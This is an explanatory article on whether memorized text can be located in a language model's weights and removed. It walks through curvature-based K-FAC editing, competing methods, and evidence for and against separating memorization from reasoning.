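# Can memorization be separated from reasoning in a model's weights, and removed?

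## Memorization, knowledge and reasoning in a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Through this process, the same model may continue a newspaper article word for word, name the author of *The Origin of Species*, and solve a puzzle that appears nowhere in its training text. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities occupy different parts of the model. If they do, an engineer could in principle remove the recitation and keep the problem-solving.

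### Weights and how training sets them

A model's weights store what it retains from training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as a collection of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and puts out a single number. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions.

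Units that read the same input side by side form a layer, and their weights fit into a grid, the weight matrix, with one row per unit. Here is the matrix of a layer with two units, written out as the sum of two simpler matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1) gives the output (4, 4), because 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 in the first row and 1×1 + 3×1 = 4 in the second. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Subtracting the last matrix leaves only the one filled with 2s. The input (1, 1) still gives (4, 4), but (1, −1) now gives (0, 0). The subtraction removes the layer's response to only one of the two inputs, even though it changes all four weights and sets none of them to zero. Setting a single weight to zero, such as the 1 in the top row, is less selective because it changes the output for both inputs.

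A weight direction is a pattern of this kind, a simultaneous change across many weights that one can keep or remove as a unit. If (1, −1) were the internal signal for a memorized poem and (1, 1) the signal for a rule of grammar, removing the direction that acts on (1, −1) would delete the poem and leave the rule intact. But some signals would be mixtures of the two. The input (2, 1) gives (7, 5) before the removal and (6, 6) after it, so the removal changes its output without eliminating it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split real weight matrices into such parts, each the size of the whole matrix. They rank the parts by loss curvature, which measures how fast the model's error grows as the weights change.

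Most language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. Within a block, the attention layer carries information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Researchers often credit MLP layers with storing facts, and Merullo and colleagues edit only those layers, but attention layers may contribute too. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia, a family of openly published models. They found that attention layers were also involved, and that the lower layers of the network were involved most.

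Training begins with random weights and a great deal of text. The model predicts each next token, and the loss scores the prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, stating how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Each training step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

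new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5, gradient descent changes a weight of 3 to 2.95, whether the training text illustrates a rule of grammar or contains a stranger's telephone number. Ordinary training has no step that stores rules and memorized passages in different places, so any separation in the finished weights is a by-product.

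Perplexity is the average loss over a long text, converted back from a logarithm. It measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Merullo and colleagues measured 19.04 for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open model. Researchers check perplexity after an edit to see whether the model can still predict ordinary language. Because perplexity averages over all kinds of text, it can barely change even when one narrow skill gets much worse.

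### Three meanings of memorization

Verbatim memorization is the ability to continue a training passage word for word from its opening. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the opening of a passage, generating the most probable token at each step, and comparing the result with the original. Merullo and colleagues use an opening of 64 tokens and a continuation of 48, while Eichin and colleagues use 32 tokens for each. They also leave out repetitive passages, which a model can continue without having stored them.

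Minor changes can make a memorized passage fail the test. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the passages they drew from an existing list of memorized ones, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. A single changed word also counts as a failure, which is too strict for some purposes. In an example from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, GPT-4 continued an article about the taxi industry for several paragraphs with only scattered changes, such as "medallions" where the newspaper had printed "cabs". *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives lawyers a definition that covers such cases. By this definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text.

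A second meaning of memorization comes from the study of image classifiers. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on a standard collection of photographs with random labels and otherwise unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new photographs they did no better than guessing, with an error of 90 percent across ten classes. No rule connected the pictures to their labels, so the networks could only have stored the pairings.

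Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the idea into a definition. Train a network repeatedly with a given example in the training set, then repeatedly with that one example left out. The memorization score is the difference between two probabilities:

score = Pr(network gives the recorded label, trained with the example) − Pr(network gives the recorded label, trained without it)

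In an invented example, an ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the network can learn nearly all it needs from the other cat photographs. The same photograph labeled "truck" might score 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies this method to text by comparing models trained with and without a given document.

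*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the expense of retraining as a practical obstacle to such tests. Experimenters can avoid retraining by using label noise, which means putting wrong labels on a known share of the training set. The share is usually 10 percent in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023). A network that reproduces those wrong labels must have memorized them.

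Knowing a fact is different from both memorizing text and reasoning. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) use the term "factual memorization" for cases where a model can reproduce the content of a passage in completely different words. To study it, they had GPT-4o invent events, people and places and write about them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of document. They then trained models on the documents and tested them with questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the source. They note that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. Training on bare structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, while more varied documents worked better.

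A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights, with no source in the prompt. A closed-book task tests this knowledge directly, while an open-book task supplies a text that contains the answer. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is normally closed-book, but Merullo and colleagues make it open-book by adding the relevant Wikipedia page. If an edit lowers the closed-book score and leaves the open-book score unchanged, the model can still find answers in a text but has lost some of its access to stored facts.

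The same text can count as memorized under one of these meanings but not under another. A model may perfectly recite a famous speech that appears thousands of times in its training data, yet the speech's leave-one-out score will be close to zero, because deleting one copy leaves all the others. "Paris is the capital of France" scores close to zero for the same reason. A wrong sum in one obscure document can score high even if the model cannot recite the page around it. An experiment that removes verbatim passages is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to facts or mislabeled examples.

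### Where reasoning begins

Reasoning here means reaching an answer by applying rules or steps to new material. Researchers measure it with tasks, and a result applies primarily to the task that produced it. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. BIG-Bench Hard includes puzzles such as deciding whether a series of turns and steps leads back to the starting point. Another task uses Boar Etruscan, a made-up language resembling pig latin, for which the model has little to rely on besides the rules in the prompt.

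Even with named tasks, reasoning is hard to distinguish from memory. "Paris is the capital of France" looks memorized because a model must have learned that specific fact from its training text. It also looks general, because the model can use it in sentences that weren't in that text. But this generality has limits. Berglund and colleagues, as summarized in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), showed that models that learn "A is B" frequently fail to infer "B is A".

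The sum 17 + 58 is harder to classify as memorization or reasoning. A model may add 7 and 8, carry the 1 and add the tens. But a model with billions of weights has room for all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so it may instead have memorized the answer. The output is 75 either way. Merullo and colleagues could not determine which explanation fits the arithmetic of the model they edited.

Solving a logic puzzle can require memorized knowledge as well as reasoning. In the expression "False or not (True) and False", the convention is to evaluate "not" first, then "and", then "or". So "not (True)" is False, "False and False" is False, and "False or False" is False. The expression may not have appeared in training, but unless the prompt states the order of operations, the model has to recall the convention from training. A model that had lost the convention could fail the puzzle even if its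 other abilities were intact.

One way to probe such mixtures is to change a problem's content but keep its form. If a model does well on a document about real people but poorly on a matching one about invented people, it probably relied partly on recall. *MemoReason* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose. According to the paper, it is an open question how much of model performance comes from abstract reasoning, pattern matching or factual memorization.

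### Four claims about removal

Arguments about separating memorization from reasoning involve four claims that are easy to run together:

1. Researchers can locate the content, meaning that they can point to weights, neurons or directions that matter for producing it.
2. The content sits apart from other abilities, so that those weights do little else.
3. An editor can remove the content without damage to what remains.
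4. Removing the content improves something else, such as accuracy on reasoning tasks.

Finding where a model memorizes does not show that memorization is separate from the model's other abilities. Maini and colleagues took trained image classifiers and reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. The layers that mattered for mislabeled images, which the classifiers had to memorize, were similar to those that mattered for correctly labeled ones, so comparing whole layers did not separate memorization from the rest of what the classifiers had learned.

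Removing knowledge can harm a model's performance even if that knowledge is stored separately from reasoning. One question in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, describes a man with shoulder pain and asks which muscle is responsible. A model without knowledge of anatomy would fail it even if all its reasoning skills were intact. A claim that removal did no damage also depends on what the researchers measured afterward, since a loss that would show up on a closed-book quiz may not show up in perplexity. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed memories from a model, because memorized text tends to resurface after further training.

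The fourth claim, that removing memorized content improves reasoning, needs separate justification, because deleting useless content would leave reasoning unchanged. Reasoning would improve only if the memorized content had been interfering with it, or if removing that content freed capacity that further training could use.

### Why people want removal, and four views of whether it can work

Privacy is one reason to remove memorized text from a model. Web text contains telephone numbers and email addresses, and Jurafsky and Martin note that attempts to filter them out do not always succeed. Feldman adds that a model might memorize medical records and private messages. Copyright is a second reason. A developer can block recitation in the model's output, for instance by checking each answer against a database of protected works. But Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the model still contains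 the memorized text and so counts as a copy under US copyright law. They list changing the model among the developer's options and take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases. A third reason is the hope that a model without memorized content could be smaller and still reason well.

There are four competing views on whether memorization can be separated from reasoning in a model's weights and removed. Merullo and colleagues hold that ordinary training already leaves memorized text in weight directions that researchers can find and remove. The opposing view is that memorization and reasoning share the same machinery. *Reason to Rote* (2025) supports this view with models trained on addition problems that included some wrong answers. The models still computed the intermediate steps of the real sum even as they retrieved the wrong answer. Maini and colleagues' experiments suggest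 a third view, that developers can separate the two during training by reserving certain neurons for memorized examples. The fourth view, based on Feldman's theory, is that the two depend on each other, because when many kinds of case are rare, a learning algorithm that does not memorize rare examples will also do worse on new ones.

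## The view that memorized text has its own weight directions

The strongest case that ordinary training already separates memorized text from general ability comes from Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire. They argue that recitation depends mostly on weight directions that have little effect on the model's average prediction. To test this, they used the curvature of the loss to estimate how much each direction matters, removed the low-curvature directions from a few layers, and counted the memorized passages the model could still recite.

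### How researchers measure curvature

At the end of training, small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss much, so the gradient is close to zero. The effect of a small change d then depends mainly on second derivatives:

$$\text{change in loss}\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd$$

H is the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. For a model with a single weight, H is a single number. If H is 10, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. If H is 0.1, the same move raises the loss by 0.0005.

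With several weights, the Hessian also records how they interact. Consider an invented model with two weights and this Hessian:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.99\\-0.99&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing either weight by 1 raises the loss by 0.5. Increasing both by 1 raises it by only 0.01, because the two changes nearly cancel out, while increasing one by 1 and decreasing the other by 1 raises it by 1.99. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of this matrix, so their effects on the loss add up. Their curvatures, 0.01 and 1.99, are the eigenvalues. A method that examined one weight at a time would rate both weights as equally important and miss the direction that barely raises the loss. Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *EigenDamage* by removing directions instead of single weights when they compressed image classifiers.

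The full Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 11,000 columns has 44 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 1.9 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore start from a related quantity, the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. They run the model on some text, draw a next token from the model's own predicted probabilities, and calculate s, the gradient of that token's log probability. The Fisher information is the average of these gradients multiplied by themselves:

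$$F=\mathbb{E}[\,s\,s^{\top}]$$

Along a direction d of length 1, the estimated curvature is the average of (s·d)², which is never negative. Wang and colleagues explain that F can stand in for H because, for a model that outputs probabilities over classes or tokens, the two are nearly equal once the model fits its training data well. Estimating F doesn't require labeled text, because the model itself generates the token.

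F is as large as H, so a further shortcut is necessary. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each weight matrix separately and ignores interactions between layers. Suppose a matrix receives the input a, and g is the gradient at its output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then the product of the i-th entry of g and the j-th entry of a. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

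$$F\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\quad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the matrix above, G and A together have 137 million entries. Averaging separately is exact only if inputs and gradients vary independently, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that in practice they do not.

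### Why a sharp memory looks flat on average

Earlier research linked memorization to high curvature, which seems to contradict an edit that removes low-curvature directions. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) measured how sharply the loss on an image curves as its pixels change, averaged over training. They compared the results with leave-one-out memorization scores, which Feldman and Zhang had calculated by training thousands of networks. The cosine similarity, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when two lists are proportional, was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs. Garg and colleagues needed only one training run per collection.

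They also planted wrong labels in 1 to 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a related collection. A mislabeled image had higher curvature than a correctly labeled one 93 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 91 percent on CIFAR-100, where an existing method did better. The images with the highest curvature included identical photographs with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby", which a network can fit only by memorizing. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate images, curvature tracks how much the model memorizes overall but cannot indicate how often it copies a particular image.

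Merullo and colleagues vary the weights, while Garg and colleagues varied the pixels, but Merullo's group considers this difference unimportant here. Averaging the curvature over many examples, as Merullo's group does, resolves the contradiction. For example, 100 training examples might all use one shared direction, perhaps for making verbs agree with their subjects. If its curvature is 1 in each example, its average is 1. One of the examples might be a memorized passage that also has a private direction, whose curvature is 20 for that passage and 0 for the other 99 examples. The private direction's average curvature is then 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. It is 20 times as curved as the shared direction for the memorized passage alone, but one fifth as curved over the whole set.

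Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, who used the exact Fisher information and found a similar separation in small networks, write the argument as a formula:

$$F=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}F_x$$

When values are averaged over the |D| examples in the set D, a direction that matters to only one example has its value divided by about |D|, while one that matters to all of them keeps its value. The ranking therefore depends on the text used to calculate it. For example, if all 100 examples were copies of the memorized passage, its direction would average 20 and rank first. By this reasoning, text that recurs constantly in the training data should be harder to remove than text that appears in only a few documents.

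K-FAC can exaggerate the contrast. Suppose the private direction's curvature of 20 is the product of a squared input of 10 and a squared gradient of 2, and that both are zero for the other 99 examples. Their averages over all 100 examples are 0.1 and 0.02. K-FAC treats the two as independent and multiplies these averages, which gives 0.002, while the true average curvature is 0.2. If the shared direction has a squared input and a squared gradient of 1 every time, its estimate stays at 1. This error helps an edit that targets rare content, but a very low K-FAC value can overstate how flat a direction is. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects for the independence assumption.

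Other experiments support the idea that memorized examples use directions that few other examples share. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measured the effective rank of all training examples' final-layer gradients, roughly the number of directions they spread over, while image classifiers were learning. The effective rank peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60 percent of the labels were wrong. Among the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread, 69 to 96 percent had wrong labels, depending on the network and dataset. Bathula and Joshi's mathematical explanation is that wrong labels push gradients into directions that were previously weak or unused. But the spread shrank again once the networks had fitted the wrong labels, so the finding is more about how memorization forms than where a finished network stores it. *On the Geometry of Memorization* (Bathula)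 reports a similar contrast in networks' internal representations, where random labels produced a few tall spikes of second-order variation instead of the smooth spread seen with structured labels.

### The edit, step by step

An MLP layer in OLMo-2 contains three weight matrices: the gate and up projections, which read the incoming signal, and the down projection, which writes the result back. Merullo and colleagues edit one matrix W at a time, as follows:

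1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model in sequences of 512. Record the inputs a and the output gradients g, leaving out the last position of each sequence, and average them into A and G.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both matrices. Each eigenvector v of A is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue μ measures how strongly that pattern occurs in the text. Each eigenvector u of G is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the predictions are to that pattern.
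3. Rewrite W in terms of these patterns. The coefficient C<sub>ij</sub> = u<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Wv<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly W turns input pattern j into output pattern i.
4. Score each pair of patterns by the product λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in that direction.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest scores until their sum reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 60 percent.
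6. Set all other coefficients to zero and rebuild the matrix from the pairs that remain:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), used earlier to explain weight directions, can illustrate the procedure. Suppose that (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, are the eigenvectors of both G and A. Let the eigenvalues be 4 and 1 for G, and 3 and 1 for A. There are four pairs:

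| Output pattern | Input pattern | Product of eigenvalues | Running share of total | Coefficient in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 95% | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | 2 |

With a threshold of 60 percent of the curvature, the edit keeps only the first of the four pairs and produces the same matrix of 2s as before, which no longer responds to (1, −1). At 75 percent, it would keep the first two pairs. The threshold therefore does not indicate what share of the directions survives.

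The ranking ignores the coefficients, so the second pair, whose coefficient is zero, outranks the fourth. Someone who only wanted to compress the network would instead rank the pairs by how much damage removing each one does. Wang and colleagues start from a formula in which this damage is half the curvature times the squared coefficient. Removing the fourth pair would do ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 units of damage, and removing the second would do none. Ranking by curvature alone is suited to removing memorized text, because it discards a rarely used direction even when W responds to it strongly, as W might for a memorized passage.

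These damage estimates hold only for small changes, and setting many coefficients to zero at once is a large change. So researchers have to test the edited model to find out what it has lost.

### Recitation before and after the edit

Before changing any weights, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized and ordinary text produce different internal signals. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, weight directions in the lower half of the curvature ranking responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while those in the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to ordinary text. Between these bands, the relative response to memorized text fell as curvature rose. The differences are of degree, since both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ranking.

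For the main test, the researchers collected 1,000 memorized passages from Dolma, a training dataset for the OLMo models, and removed near-duplicates. They used half of the passages to choose settings and half to measure the results. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings. With the best settings, the edit changed the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and kept 60 percent of the curvature.

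The main comparison is with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, meaning that it needs a list of passages to remove. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which trains a mask to select individual weights for deletion. The training objective favors weights that the model needs for the listed passages and penalizes selecting weights that it needs for other text. Without the penalty, the method can damage general ability even when a better choice of weights exists. In a small model of number sequences, the version without it reduced recitation of planted sequences from 99.5 to 1.1 percent, but accuracy on ordinary sequences fell from 97 to 62 percent. With the penalty, recitation fell to zero and accuracy stayed at 97 percent.

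Merullo and colleagues obtained the following results on OLMo-2 7B. In a near match, at most a quarter of the tokens need changing. The last row shows results for singular-value truncation, a simpler edit that uses no curvature estimates.

| Model | Training text, exact | Training text, near match | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near match | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
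| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |

The historical quotations are the more important test. BalancedSubnet was trained to suppress a particular list of texts, so its weaker result on other text is unsurprising. The curvature edit removed most of the quotations without a list of texts to target. If each memorized passage were stored in its own unrelated place, an edit tuned on web text would have had little effect on the quotations. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, concludes that large collections of memorized examples occupy a common region of the curvature ranking, even if they do not share a particular layer.

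General damage to the model could account for much of the fall to 3.4 percent on training text, because the model must get 48 tokens right in a row. If an edit left each token with an independent 93 percent chance of being correct, the model would recite only 0.93⁴⁸, or 3 percent, of the passages. If it had to get only eight tokens right, it would recite 56 percent. General damage is a less likely explanation of the drop to 16.1 percent on the quotations. BalancedSubnet, which serves as a rough control, raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model could still complete 60 percent of the quotations. A stricter control would remove randomly chosen directions until perplexity rose by the same amount.

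The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20 percent and weakened the model's factual recall and arithmetic, though the model mostly kept its performance on logic puzzles. Merullo and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91, so BalancedSubnet changed the model's ordinary predictions less by this metric. But its output on memorized passages was much worse. Given the opening of such a passage, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often repeated the word "measure" over and over, while the curvature-edited model usually wrote a plausible continuation.

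Sample outputs from the curvature-edited model fit the prediction that very common text is harder to remove. The model could no longer complete the witches' chant from *Macbeth* and repeated "toil and trouble" instead. In a passage from the first Harry Potter book, it wrongly placed the Dursleys' house in London. But it still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly and finished the sentence about the quick brown fox. These are only a few examples, and they weren't chosen to test the effect of repetition.

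The 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 gave a similar but weaker result. Exact recitation fell from 98.5 to 2.8 percent on training text and to 27.7 percent on quotations, while perplexity rose from 23.19 to 26.53. After BalancedSubnet was applied, the model still recited 57.0 percent of the quotations.

Some of the suppressed text can still be recovered. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, following a stress test by Huang and colleagues, the average length of an exact match about doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for their method and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. Two older methods did worse in Huang and colleagues' tests, with matches of about 35 tokens after the perturbation.

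The recitation figures also come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. A passage the model does not recite this way may still be its second most probable continuation. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a broader test on a different edit, which changes what selected neurons add to the model's internal signal. They generated 21 outputs per passage with greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. On OLMo-7B, an earlier model, at least one output still came close to the original after the edit for 24 percent of 634 passages. Including such outputs in the test of the curvature edit could raise its 3.4 percent recitation figure but not lower it.

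### Wrong labels in an image classifier

It is hard to know what a model would output if it had not memorized a given text. This is easier with mislabeled images, because each also has a correct label. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, on ImageNet with random labels for 10 percent of the training images. They then edited its first and last MLP layers, keeping 75 percent of the curvature.

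Before the edit, the network gave the planted label for 81.6 percent of the mislabeled images and the true label for 10.5 percent. Afterward, it gave the planted label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

The best evidence for separability in this research is that, after removal of the wrong labels, the network classified two thirds of the mislabeled images correctly, even though training had never shown it their correct labels. If recognizing an object and storing a wrong label had depended on the same directions, removing the labels would have left the network unable to classify these images. Most of its ability to recognize them must therefore have survived alongside the wrong labels.

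The gain on new images also supports the claim that removing memorized content can improve general performance. The conditions were favorable, however, because the memorized labels were deliberately wrong and of no use for any other image. A network trained in the same way on clean labels reached 77.2 percent accuracy, so the edit recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to label noise.

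The separation depended on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. When Merullo and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 0.6, stronger weight decay usually produced a sharper division between the directions for mislabeled and ordinary images. The division sharpened markedly at about 0.3, the standard value they used in their main experiment. A network trained with little weight decay might therefore be harder to edit in this way.

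### Does the result depend on curvature?

Singular-value truncation raises doubts about whether curvature explains the results. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. A component's singular value measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that input pattern. Truncation removes the components with the smallest singular values, which can be computed from the matrix alone, without text or gradients.

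On OLMo-2 7B, truncation left 3.0 percent of the training passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations, about the same as the curvature edit, and its perplexity was slightly lower. The two-by-two example shows how this can happen, since its singular values are 4 and 2 and removing the smaller component leaves the same matrix of 2s as the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that large matrices behave similarly because they respond most strongly to the most common input patterns, but they did not test this directly.

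This near tie supports the claim that memorized text is separable, since two different rankings lead to the same result. It gives less support to the claim that curvature identifies where the text is. The two edits also changed different layers. The best truncation changed only layer 21, where it removed half of the components of the gate projection and 0.5 percent of those in the other two matrices. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25. Since either edit stops most recitation, neither set of layers can be the text's sole location. A simpler interpretation is that recitation depends on a series of layers and fails when any one of them is disrupted.

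The curvature edit performed better than truncation in some comparisons. In the 1-billion-weight model, truncation left 39.6 percent of the quotations, while the curvature edit left 27.7 percent. In the vision transformer, the two methods suppressed the planted labels equally well, but truncation recovered only 58.9 percent of the true labels, against 66.5 percent for the curvature edit, and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 percent. Two of the sample texts from the truncated language model also contained odd or incoherent wording, which the researchers did not see after the curvature edit.

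Both edits need some examples of memorized text. The curvature ranking requires none, but Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by trying different combinations and measuring how much recitation remained. They hope that a better understanding will make this step unnecessary. For now, anyone editing a new model would first have to find passages it had memorized. Goodfire describes the method as "not yet mature" and warns that it can be heavy-handed while still missing some memorized examples. The researchers do not claim that it erases memorized text completely.

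No one seems to have published a replication on a language model outside the OLMo-2 family. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public attempt on a smaller model by the Hugging Face user omrifahn, provides code and lists the original figures as targets, but gives no results of its own. The user had to guess which layers to edit because the original paper does not specify them for the 1-billion-weight model. The instructions also load an earlier OLMo release instead of OLMo-2. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* also proposes multiplying each curvature score by the squared coefficient, which would bring the ranking closer to the damage formula used for compression.

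Related methods offer some indirect support. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits language models by changing weights only along low-curvature directions, estimated with K-FAC. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies a similar restriction to unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Its method changed predictions on the material the model was supposed to keep less than ordinary retraining of all the weights did, and the change was smaller still when the method excluded more of the high-curvature directions. This suggests that changing weights along low-curvature directions has less effect on what a model should keep. It does not show whether the model's memorized text was in those directions.

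## The view that memorization and general ability share the same machinery

The opposing view is that a model recites a passage with largely the same components it uses to write new sentences, so an edit that stops the recitation will also damage its general writing ability. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who looked for a place where a network stores what it has memorized and found none. Other evidence comes from experiments in which memorized text was harder to remove when it resembled ordinary text.

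### The search for a memorizing layer

Early studies of image classifiers suggested that memorization happens in the last few layers. Baldock and colleagues concluded in 2021 that early layers learn general features and later layers memorize. Maini and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on networks trained on data in which 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

They first compared gradients. The mislabeled images made up a tenth of the training set, yet their combined gradient was about as large as that of all the correctly labeled images, and no layer stood out. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

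In the layer-resetting test described earlier, resetting the final layers had little effect on the mislabeled images, even when the restored weights came from before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. The layers that did matter varied by network design.

In a third test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their original wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images. The frozen layers must have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. The test can show that a layer is unnecessary for memorization, but not that it is necessary, because if the wrong labels do not come back, retraining may have found different weights that also fit the correct labels.

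Maini and colleagues then tested individual neurons. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, they switched off neurons or channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) one at a time until the network changed its answer. At each step they chose the one that mattered most to that image and least to a random batch of others. They had to switch off 5.1 on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The critical neurons were spread over several layers, largely the same ones for both kinds of image.

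The small number of neurons per image may not show that memorization in general can be separated at a finer scale than the layer, because a wrong label is an unusual memory. The network's general features already favor the true label, so disrupting a few neurons may be enough to change the output to that label. A memorized passage of text has no such competing answer, and the model's general knowledge of language usually helps to produce it.

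Memorization appears even more localized in image generators. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied 500 prompts that made Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, reproduce training pictures. Switching off a few neurons, often just one, made the model generate varied new pictures instead. These neurons sit in the layers that pass the text prompt to the image-making part of the network. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe them as triggers and believe that other parts of the network do the copying. Disabling a trigger can therefore stop the copying without removing the stored content.

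### Natural passages and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested directly whether the kind of text matters. They trained language models with about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In the first version, the training set contained 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each, and the model memorized the repeated ones. In the second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each of 100 stories and repeated those 128 times instead.

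Ghosal and colleagues then tried to remove the memorized text by switching off neurons in the MLP layers, which they chose using pruning and integrated gradients. The pruning method learns which neurons can be removed while the model still reproduces a passage, and marks the rest as important. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as its activation grows from zero to its actual value. After each removal, they measured how much the loss had risen on the memorized text and on new stories.

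Integrated gradients could be used to remove the random strings with little damage to the model. The natural stories were harder to remove with this method, and attempts to do so caused more damage. Pruning only partly removed either kind of text, and it also did more damage when the target was a natural story. During training, the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones fell together. Networks trained on wrong labels, by contrast, tend to learn the general pattern first and memorize the exceptions in a separate phase.

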